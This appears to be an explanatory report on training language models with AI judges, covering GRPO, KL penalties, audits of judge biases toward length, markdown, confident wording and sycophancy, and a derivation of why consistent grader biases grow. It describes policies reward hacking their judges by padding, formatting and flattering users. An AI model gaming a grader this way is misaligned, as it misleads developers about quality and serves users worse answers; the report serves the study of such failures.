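# How optimization against an AI judge magnifies its small biases into dominant policy traits

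## How an AI judge's scores train another model

A large language model is a program that writes text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece given the text so far, then draws one according to those probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text, then teach it to answer questions through further training, called post-training. In one post-training method, reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and the training program changes the model's internal weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

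A simple program can grade arithmetic or code by comparing the result with an answer key or running tests. No such program exists for medical advice or a letter of complaint. People can grade those, but it takes time and money. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) proposed using a strong language model instead, and found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. The goal was to compare finished chatbots. Developers have since used the same kind of grader in training, a practice that *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) surveys as reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

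An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares another model's answers, and the policy is the model being trained. A judge with a slight bias towards long answers misranks some close cases when it is used for evaluation. When its scores are used for training, the bias also affects what the policy writes next, which the judge then scores again. This report covers how far that process goes and when it does harm.

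### One prompt through the loop

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete loop of this kind. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, and the judge was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One of the roughly 20,000 medical prompts describes a 50-year-old man of 65 kg with severe metabolic acidosis and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. The usual formula yields 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends about 150 because rapid overcorrection is dangerous.

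The policy writes sixteen answers to this prompt. It samples at random, so the answers differ. Some may recommend the full 780 and others 150, and some may show the calculation while others skip it. The judge receives each answer with a list of criteria and returns a score, which the program rescales to between 0 and 1. The training algorithm then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Training continues on the next prompts with the slightly altered policy.

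The algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. For answer $i$ in a group, with score $r_i$, it computes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's scores and $s$ is their standard deviation, which measures their spread. A positive advantage raises the answer's probability and a negative one lowers it. Four answers with scores of 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.14, so their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Scores of 0.68, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.72 give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies a small gap when the group contains no larger one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of grader errors, points out that some variants leave the division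 out. Because the mean is subtracted, a judge that inflates every score equally has no effect on the advantages, and a group whose answers all score the same produces no update.

In this basic form of GRPO, every word of an answer receives the same advantage. If the best of the sixteen answers states the right dose and also uses bold headings, the update makes both more likely. Training can separate the effect of the dose from that of the headings only by comparing many groups of answers over many prompts.

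### Forms of judging

The simplest way to use a judge is to ask it for a single score. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge is asked to write out its reasoning and then rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. This method needs only one call to the judge per answer, but Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores may miss subtle differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes.

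In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. The order of the two answers can also sway the verdict, so a careful user runs each comparison twice with the order swapped. Pairwise verdicts can also serve as a training signal. For example, *Open Rubric System* (2026) compares answers criterion by criterion and combines the verdicts outside the judge.

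A reference answer helps when the judge might not know the solution. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually specific to the prompt. The bicarbonate question has seven. Two are essential (apply the formula, recommend about 150 mEq), three are important (explain why the correction is only partial, show the steps, use the patient's data), one is optional (interpret the base deficit), and one describes a pitfall (failing to mention the risk of overcorrection). In one version of their method Gunjal and colleagues had the judge return yes or no for each item and computed the reward as the weighted share of items met:

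$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $c_j$ the verdict on item $j$ (1 or 0) and $w_j$ its weight: 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. An answer that works through the formula with the patient's data but recommends the full 780 mEq without a warning earns 2.4 of 5.3 points, a score of 0.45. An answer that applies the formula, recommends 150 mEq and explains the partial correction and the reason for it scores 0.68. Adding the worked steps and the patient's data raises that second score to 0.94.

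Another version, in which the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, worked better. After training on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the policy scored 23.9% on held-out conversations when its reward was a bare single score, 31.7% when the judge also saw a reference answer, and 35.9% when it saw a rubric. These results call for some caution because gpt-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the paper's main HealthBench comparison. The rubric's relative gain over the bare score reached 31% in that comparison, but only 7% on multiple-choice science questions, which have fixed answers.

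All these judges differ from the older tool for the same job, the reward model. A reward model is a language model that developers train on preference data (pairs of answers with the preferred one labeled) to give the preferred answer a higher score. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) built reward models from GPT-3 models by adding one output for the score. A reward model's criteria are stored in its weights, where nobody can read them. An AI judge takes its criteria from a prompt that a developer can rewrite in a minute, and it can explain its score. It often needs no training for the task, although developers also train some models specifically for judging. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, discusses AI judges under generative reward modeling because they generate their scores as text.

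Even when an AI judge's criteria are readable, its scores may also depend on other things. Wang and colleagues describe training against an AI judge as optimizing for one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots and linguistic biases.

### The penalty for straying

A training run that only raised the score could carry the policy anywhere the judge happened to score highly. Most descriptions of the method therefore subtract a charge for distance from the starting point. Lambert's textbook states the objective, in slightly different notation, as

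$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward for the answers $y$ that the policy $\pi$ writes to prompts $x$. In the second, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, which is the model before this training, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. A larger coefficient $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, which limits how far it can change to increase its reward. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, write the same objective with an AI judge's rubric score as the reward.

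KL divergence measures how much less probable the trained policy's answers are under the reference policy. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the trained and reference policies give an answer, averaged over many answers drawn from the trained policy. Identical models have a divergence of zero. If the trained policy opens every answer with a phrase that the reference policy used once in a hundred answers, and is otherwise unchanged, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the reference policy already used the phrase in half its answers, the divergence is only log 2, or about 0.7 nats. The penalty is therefore smaller when training amplifies a habit that was already common.

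The KL penalty also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Gao and colleagues note that a very small, targeted change can alter a model's behaviour substantially while keeping the KL divergence small. Some recipes omit the penalty, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains on mathematics with a rule-based checker. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective has an exact formula, which is the starting point for the theory of why consistent errors grow.

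Optimization against a judge does not require training. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes $n$ answers, the judge scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The model's weights never change, but the selected answers follow a different distribution from the model's original one, at a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 nats for sixteen answers and 5.9 for a thousand.

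Selection alone can magnify a trait. Suppose one answer in ten opens by complimenting the user, and the judge scores all answers the same except for a tiny bonus for the compliment. If the user is shown the highest-scoring of sixteen answers (best-of-n selection, with n = 16), they see a compliment 81% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the sixteen contains one. Any bonus, however small, would give the same result. Real answers differ in many other ways that affect the score, so the effect is normally weaker. In reinforcement learning, each round also starts from the policy the last round produced. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimization, so equal KL divergence doesn't indicate equal optimization across the two methods.

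### Bias, growth and harm

The proxy reward is the score that training raises. It stands in for the quality that developers want, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the combined rubric score a proxy objective. The gold standard is an independent measure of that quality, which may be a panel of experts, an answer key, or a second grader that played no part in training. Gao and colleagues could not afford to buy enough labels from people, so they used a large reward model as the gold standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. The gold score rose at first, then entered a stage called overoptimization, in which it fell while the policy's proxy reward was still rising.

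Discussions of AI judges often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the judge is biased, meaning it scores one kind of answer higher than another of equal quality. Researchers can test this on a fixed set of answers without training anything. The second is that a trait grew more common in the policy's answers, which requires counting the trait before and after training. The third is that training did harm by lowering the true quality of those answers, which nobody can detect without a gold standard.

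Each can occur without the others. A judge may favour something that the policy never writes, and training can't reinforce it because only sampled answers receive scores. A trait may also grow under an unbiased judge. For example, the bicarbonate answer that scored 0.94 is longer than the one that scored 0.68, but it scored higher because of content that the rubric lists, so a policy trained on that rubric should write longer answers.

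Liu and colleagues report a case where growth and harm did not occur together. They trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the same medical rubrics with different judges. They then tested the resulting policies on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, with answers cut off at 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 4,000 characters.

| Judge used in training | HealthBench score | Mean length (characters) | Answers reaching 4,000 characters |
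|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.266 | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.310 | 3,016 | 16.3% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.296 | 3,869 | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.317 | 4,260 | 76.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.208 | 4,742 | 97.0% |

Answers grew at least 87% longer under all four judges, and the score rose under three of them. The policy trained against gpt-oss-120b scored below its starting point, but nearly all its answers hit the length limit, and this truncation probably accounts for much of the drop. On a larger set of prompts with a limit of 8,192 tokens, the same policy scored 0.322, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. The comparison is inexact because the two prompt sets differ.

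These scores are not a true gold standard, because they come from gpt-4o-mini, which is also one of the training judges. Liu and colleagues regraded the saved answers with a model from another family, GLM-5.3-Flash, and the policies kept a similar ranking. The extra length did not raise the scores, at least under gpt-4o-mini. When the researchers added an explicit length penalty to that judge's reward, the mean answer shrank from 3,869 characters to 1,815, and the score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314.

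## What audits of AI judges find about length, formatting and tone

All four policies that Liu and colleagues trained wrote longer answers by the end of training. The judges may have favoured length itself, or the longer answers may have met more of the rubric. An audit can help separate these explanations. The auditor has the judge score or compare a fixed set of answers, then checks whether the verdicts vary with a surface feature (a property of an answer's form, such as length, lists or tone).

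Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish bias from ordinary error. If a judge accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because it missed the arithmetic, that is an error but not a bias, because it doesn't favour any surface feature.

### How to measure a preference

The easiest way to audit a judge is to use answers that already exist. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a standard test set with human verdicts. The judges included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from early 2026. For each judge, they calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The largest value was 0.010, for gpt-4o-mini, and 17 of the 21 judges were below 0.005. According to them, studies from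 2023 had traced 20–40% of the variance in verdicts to the effects of length, so they concluded that verbosity bias had fallen substantially.

This is some evidence of progress, but a correlation cannot tell a judge's taste for length from the quality of the longer answers. A simple model of a verdict shows why:

$$\Pr(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma(\alpha\,\Delta q + \beta\,\Delta \ell)$$

Here $\Delta q$ is A's advantage in quality, $\Delta \ell$ is its extra length, $\beta$ is the bias, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. An auditor who compares verdicts with length alone measures a mixture of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so a fair judge looks biased if the longer answers in the set happen to be better, and a biased judge can look fair if they are worse. Adding a measure of quality to the regression would help, but Norman and colleagues didn't include one in their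 length figures. They also used a single prompt and switched off the built-in reasoning of models that have it, and they warn against reading their result as proof that the problem is solved.

Editing answers gives the auditor more control. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took answers that contained a pattern such as bold text and removed only that pattern, producing 200 otherwise identical pairs per pattern. Length is harder to edit because extra words can add content or damage it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. They compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six computer science graduate students checked the edits by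 rating 250 padded answers against the originals on a scale from much worse to much better, with three raters for each pair.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether judges would choose a worse answer because it had the feature. They took pairs of answers in which people had preferred one, then had a model remove the feature from the better answer and add it to the worse one. In their example for confident wording, the right answer plainly states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, while the wrong one opens with "Undoubtedly". They kept a pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the original human choice, so a judge that chose correctly before the edit and wrongly after it made an error. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts that flipped for eight of the judges.

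| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0 | 12.2 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 11.6 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 17.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.3 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 51.2 | 53.2 | 68.4 |
| Auto-J-13B | 73.8 | 61.9 | 45.5 |

Prometheus and Auto-J are models that developers trained specifically for judging, and they did far worse than the strong general-purpose models at the top.

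Some of these flips are noise, because almost any edit can change the verdict on a close pair. Zhou and colleagues also counted verdicts that went from wrong to right, pooled over the twelve kinds of bias they tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 correct verdicts out of 4,504 pairs but gained 291, a net loss of about 2% of the pairs. Auto-J lost 1,149 and gained 201, a net loss of 21%. The percentages in the table therefore probably overstate the directional part of the strongest judges' error. The filter has the opposite effect, because it removed any pair on which the added feature swayed Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has strong biases of its own.

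### Length

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges* (not the paper by Liu and colleagues with the same main title), built two sets of answer pairs to separate the effects of length and quality. In 50 pairs, a model had expanded an answer to about 2.8 times its length without adding new facts. In another 25, the shorter answer was a full answer cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer one was more complete. A judge that responds only to length should pick the longer answer in both sets, while one that responds to quality should pick it only in the second.

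All five judges chose the complete answer over the truncated one in 88–100% of cases, but they disagreed about padding. The padding scores below are the share of pairs where the judge chose the padded answer minus the share where it chose the shorter one, so 0 means no preference. The last column uses the same method to compare markdown answers (with headings, bold text and lists) with plain prose that has the same content.

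| Judge | Preference for padding | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With only 50 pairs, the standard error on a padding score can reach about 0.14. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured padding, but the scores for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are consistent with no preference. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the padding, so the judges might respond differently to wordiness from people.

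Padded pairs have no gap in quality, and length seems to matter less when there is a clear one. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six judges on 500 pairs of answers to factual, scientific and mathematical questions, with one answer in each pair noticeably better. Lengthening an answer changed between 2.3% (GPT-4o) and 11.6% (Qwen2-72B) of verdicts, while repeating the judgement with no edit changed between 0.1% and 3.0%. As the added length increased, some judges favoured the longer answers and others turned against them.

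A figure for a judge's length bias means little without a description of the answer pairs used to measure it, because results depend heavily on the test. ChatGPT changed 10.0% of its verdicts in the test by Ye and colleagues, while GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model originally behind ChatGPT, changed 66.0% in the test by Zhou and colleagues. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, but their tests also differed. Zhou and colleagues both lengthened the worse answer and shortened the better one, which may have removed some useful detail. Their pairs also came from human preference data, in which the two answers are often close in quality.

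Length also biases judges that handle images as well as text. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that added words swayed these judges more than the order of the answers did, and that some judges strongly favoured the wordier of two answers with the same meaning.

### Lists, bold text and emojis

When content is identical, formatting usually sways a judge more than length does. In the table above, four of the five judges favoured markdown by at least 0.40, including Claude Sonnet 4, which showed no preference for padding. Bharadwaj and colleagues found the same ordering with their rewritten pairs, where the models they tested preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time.

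Zhang and colleagues tested several elements of formatting separately. With ties counted as half a win, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs, with links in 87.25%, with emojis in 86.75% and with a list in 75.75%. An unbiased judge would score about 50% on each. They also describe cases in which bold text led GPT-4 to choose the answer with worse content.

Most of the stronger judges were less swayed by formatting when it was added to the worse answer. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, such formatting flipped 12–22% of the correct verdicts of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. This suggests that formatting often settles a near-tie but less often outweighs a clear difference in content.

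### Confident wording

There is less evidence on tone. The only direct comparison of confident and hedged wording covered here uses 351 pairs built by Zhou and colleagues. Phrasing the worse answer confidently flipped 5.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 68.4% of Prometheus's. Most general-purpose judges were less sensitive to confidence than to length or formatting. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo preferred an affirmative tone in 88.75% of pairs that were otherwise the same.

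Confidence is hard to classify as a superficial feature, because "undoubtedly" makes a claim about the evidence, and it would be reasonable to trust the more confident of two honest experts. A judge does not need this cue if it can check the answer, which may be why the more capable judges resisted it. Otherwise, it may rely on the cue, even though a policy can write "undoubtedly" whether or not the evidence supports it.

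### When a preference is an error

Longer answers are sometimes better, and a list can make instructions easier to follow, so some of the preferences these audits measure may reflect good judgement, or at least a taste that AI judges share with the people they stand in for. Auditors usually check this by showing people the same pairs of answers.

Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with 100 pairs for each of five features and took the majority vote of three people on each pair. They tested three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and four reward models. Skew is how often a model prefers the answer with the exaggerated feature, which can be compared with the human rate. Miscalibration is how often the model's choice differs from the human majority on the same pair. Across all features, the models differed from the majority 39.4% of the time.

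Reward models and people agreed most on structure, the feature with the largest skew. Reward models favoured structured answers about as often as people did and differed from the human majority on only about 15% of pairs. This doesn't show that they could identify which answers needed a list, because two raters who each picked the structured answer on a random 89.5% of pairs would disagree on only 19% of them. The reward models seem to share people's preference for structure, and probably learned it from them. In a sample of their training data, annotators had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers was structured.

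The AI judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. Their skew towards length was modest, and much smaller than their skew towards structure, but it differed more from human choices. They also preferred the sycophantic answer, one that flatters or agrees with the user too readily, in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

Soumik reports a weaker human preference for formatting. Two annotators preferred the markdown version in 57% of 30 pairs, while four of the five judges preferred it in 73–97% of the same pairs and GPT-4o in 53%. If the human rate is the right standard, those four judges favored markdown too often by about 17 to 40 percentage points. But with only 30 pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of nearly 20 points, and preferring markdown to prose isn't quite the same as preferring structure. Bharadwaj and colleagues used more pairs and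 more people, and their results suggest that humans share a large part of the judges' preference for formatting.

In about 50,000 conversations in which users voted between two chatbots, Zhang and colleagues found that preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160, a difference of 20%. In a dataset that GPT-4 had labelled with overall preferences, preferred answers were 36% longer. The gap was only 13% in another GPT-4 dataset, where the judge first rated helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately. The datasets contain different answers, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that what a judge is asked affects how much it favours length. People and GPT-4 both tended to prefer bold text, lists and an affirmative tone, but only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links.

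A judge's preference can match people's and still be wrong. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes tests of how far people rely on answers worded with different degrees of certainty, and concludes that they rely too much on overconfident ones. A judge that matched human raters perfectly on tone would reproduce that mistake. Comparing judges with people identifies the preferences peculiar to AI judges, but to find out whether a preference is an error, an auditor also needs pairs of answers for which the better one is known on other grounds, such as a correct sum and a wrong one, or a complete answer and a truncated copy.

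### What a fixed set leaves out

Every figure in these audits is an average over preselected answers, but a policy in training writes its own. If a judge ignores length on nine kinds of question and rewards it heavily on a tenth, its average bias is small, but the policy can still learn to pad its answers to the tenth kind. Wang and colleagues note that strong optimization moves a policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where its scores are least reliable. Ordinary test sets contain few such outputs, such as the empty answers that some judges accept, so they cannot show that a corrected judge is safe to train against.

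Surface features seem to matter most in close comparisons, and training also produces many of these because the answers in a GRPO group often differ little in quality. GRPO then rescales rewards within each group, which can magnify even a slight bonus for length.

Liu and colleagues trained policies against two of the judges that Norman and colleagues audited. In the audit, the correlation between length and verdict was only 0.010 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.002 for gpt-oss-120b. In training, the policy trained against gpt-4o-mini more than doubled the length of its answers, and the one trained against gpt-oss-120b nearly tripled it. The audit used pairwise verdicts on general questions, while the training used rubric scores on medical ones, and some of the added length may have met rubric items. Still, nobody could have predicted either increase from the audit figures, and the larger increase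 came with the judge that had the lower correlation.

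## Theory: why consistent errors grow and random noise does not

A bias that is barely detectable in an audit can greatly change a policy, because the best policy under the penalized objective depends exponentially on the judge's score. A short derivation shows this, and also shows which grading errors grow under training and which mostly waste effort.

### The policy that training aims for

Take a single prompt and suppose the policy can set the probability of every possible answer freely. Multiply each answer's reference probability by the exponential of its score divided by β, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one:

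$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. When this replaces the score in the objective, the reference policy cancels:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

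The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every policy. The KL divergence on the right is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Now suppose the judge adds a bonus $b$ to every answer with some feature, such as a bulleted list, and that answers with and without the feature are otherwise scored alike. The bonus multiplies the weight of every answer that has the feature by $e^{b/\beta}$, so the odds of seeing the feature grow by the same factor:

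$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{b/\beta}$$

Here $p$ is the feature's share of answers before training and $p'$ is its share at the optimum. If lists appear in 10% of answers, their odds are 1 to 9. With a bonus of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and β = 0.05, the odds grow by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the share rises to 45%. At β = 0.02 the factor is $e^5$, or about 148, and the share rises to 94%. The table repeats the calculation for other starting shares. All these numbers are illustrative and assume a fixed bonus of 0.1, with all else equal.

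| Share before training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 13% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 94% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 99% |

The penalty does not prevent this because it is small for a feature that the reference policy already produces. Moving lists from 10% to 94% of answers adds about 1.96 nats of KL divergence. At β = 0.02, that is a penalty of 0.04, while the extra lists add 0.08 in bonuses. Without a penalty, there is no point where the two balance, so any positive bonus, however small, pushes the policy toward the feature until training stops.

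The same calculation works for comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider human raters whose working conditions push their choices consistently in one direction. In their hypothetical example, raters who should be indifferent between two answers choose one of them 53% of the time. A reward model that fits those choices exactly will score that answer about 0.12 higher than the other. At β = 0.05, this gap multiplies the odds of that answer relative to the other by about 11.

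### When other things are not equal

Answers with lists may also be better or worse in other ways. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the exact condition for any feature to grow. They study agreement with a user's false belief, but the result holds for any yes-or-no property of an answer. The change in the feature's share is

$$p' - p = \frac{1}{Z}\,\text{Cov}\left(g(y),\, e^{r(y)/\beta}\right)$$

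where $g$ is 1 for answers with the feature and 0 for the rest, and the covariance is over answers from the reference policy. A feature grows if it is overrepresented among high-scoring answers, whatever the reason. If lists earn a bonus of 0.1 but make answers worse by 0.04, and the judge notices, the net bonus is 0.06 and lists still grow.

Under weak pressure (large β), the change is roughly

$$p' - p \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{\beta} \times \text{(mean score with the feature − mean score without it)}$$

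For lists at 10% with a bonus of 0.1 and β = 1, the approximation and the exact formula both give a rise of 0.9 percentage points. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the reference policy almost never or almost always shows the feature. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model confident in its own knowledge therefore drifts little, because it rarely agrees with a false claim to begin with.

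Average scores can mislead under strong optimization pressure, because the exponential gives most weight to the highest-scoring answers. Suppose scores follow bell curves, and answers with a certain feature score 0.02 lower on average than the rest but vary more, with a standard deviation of 0.10 instead of 0.08. At β = 0.2, the feature's odds shrink by about 5%. Under the stronger pressure of β = 0.05, they grow by about 38%, because more of the top scores belong to answers with the feature. An auditor who compared only average scores would have concluded that the judge is biased against the feature.

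Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-n selection, in which the weight on an answer depends only on how its score ranks among the reference policy's answers. In the earlier example, nothing else separated the answers, so a tiny bonus for a compliment had the same effect as a large one. They also ran experiments with learned reward models, and report that the models often scored agreement higher and that behaviour drifted in every configuration they tested.

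The formula describes an ideal policy that can choose each answer's probability separately on each prompt. A real policy has one set of weights for all prompts, and training usually ends before it reaches the optimum, so the exponential is better read as a guide to the direction and potential size of the change than as a prediction of where a particular run will stop.

### Three kinds of grading error

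Every grader makes mistakes, but most of these mistakes do not produce a habit in the policy being trained. Whether a mistake does depends on how it relates to the grader's mistakes on other answers.

#### Noise redrawn at each grading

Suppose the judge's score is the right score plus a random amount that averages zero and changes each time the judge grades the same answer. The expected score of each answer is then correct. Since the objective depends only on expected scores, the best policy is the same as with a perfect judge.

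Random noise still makes training less efficient. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) analyse REINFORCE, a basic method that raises the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. They prove that independent, zero-mean noise leaves the expected update unchanged but adds variance, with an upper bound inversely proportional to the number of samples.

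A consistent bias does not shrink this way. Let $g$ be the correct update, $\tilde g$ the update estimated from $K$ samples under a biased reward, and $B$ the average bias that the policy collects. Timor and colleagues show that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde g - g\|^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(\tilde g^{(1)})}{K} + \|\nabla B\|^2$$

where $\text{Var}(\tilde g^{(1)})$ is the variance from a single sample. More samples shrink the first term but leave the second as it was. The second term is the rate at which the policy can collect more bias by changing its behaviour. It is zero for a judge that overrates every answer equally.

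Little of an AI judge's error seems to vary randomly from one run to the next. The judges that Ye and colleagues tested changed at most 3.0% of their verdicts when asked again, though they would probably change more on close pairs. If a judge repeats the same wrong verdict, averaging over more runs won't remove the error.

#### An error fixed to one answer

A judge may consistently overrate one particular answer, perhaps because of an odd turn of phrase, without overrating any recognizable class of answers. This error shifts the best policy toward that answer.

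The cost is easiest to calculate when everything follows a bell curve. Suppose that across the reference policy's answers to one prompt, true quality has a standard deviation of $\sigma_q$, the judge's fixed errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$ and a mean of zero, and the two are independent. Multiplying a bell curve by $e^{r/\beta}$ moves its mean and leaves its width unchanged. At the optimum,

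$$\text{quality rises by } \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\beta}, \qquad \text{error rises by } \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\beta}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}{2\beta^2}$$

With both standard deviations at 0.1 and β = 0.1, average quality rises by 0.1 and the judge's average overrating also rises by 0.1. The policy has moved 1 nat from the reference, and half of that divergence comes from selecting for the judge's errors. With a perfect judge, the same 1 nat would have raised quality by 0.14. These errors therefore reduce the quality gained per nat, but quality still improves, and stronger optimization improves it further.

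Random errors also don't carry over to other prompts. If the judge overrates an answer to a question about bicarbonate, that doesn't predict which letters of complaint it will overrate. A policy could exploit these errors only by memorizing the overrated answers for each prompt, which is hard when it sees each prompt a few times and draws sixteen answers from an enormous number of possible ones.

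#### An error shared by all answers with a feature

Now suppose the judge's score also rises by $b$ for each standard deviation of extra length, in addition to quality and the fixed errors. If length also follows a bell curve and is independent of the other two, the best policy raises mean length by $b/\beta$ standard deviations on every prompt. When $b$ and $\beta$ are both 0.02, the mean rises by one standard deviation, so 84% of answers are longer than the old average.

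In the bell-curve model, this bias has no special advantage over quality. When $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are both 0.1, it accounts for only about 2% of the variation in scores, and at β = 0.02 quality should rise by five standard deviations while length rises by one. But a policy can't improve its answers that much just by changing how often it writes each one. If it hasn't learned the right dose, it can't reliably favor answers that state it, but it can always write another paragraph. Traits that are easy to produce can therefore keep growing after gains in quality run out, which probably explains much of how a small bias becomes a dominant trait.

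Consistent errors also grow because they repeat across prompts. Suppose a judge adds 0.02 to the score of every answer with headings. In a group of sixteen answers, eight with headings and eight without, scores also vary for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between the two halves' average scores then has a standard error of 0.05, which is larger than the bonus, so the answers without headings score higher on average in about a third of such groups. Across 100 groups, the standard error falls to 0.005, and the bonus is easy to detect. Across 20,000 groups, roughly the number of medical prompts that Gunjal and colleagues used, the standard error falls below 0.0004.

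Training takes this average implicitly, because its updates accumulate in the same weights. Updates caused by noise or by errors specific to single answers point in different directions and largely cancel, while those caused by the heading bonus add up. Training can therefore pick up a preference that a person reading a sample of the judge's verdicts could easily miss.

### Random flips in pass-or-fail grading

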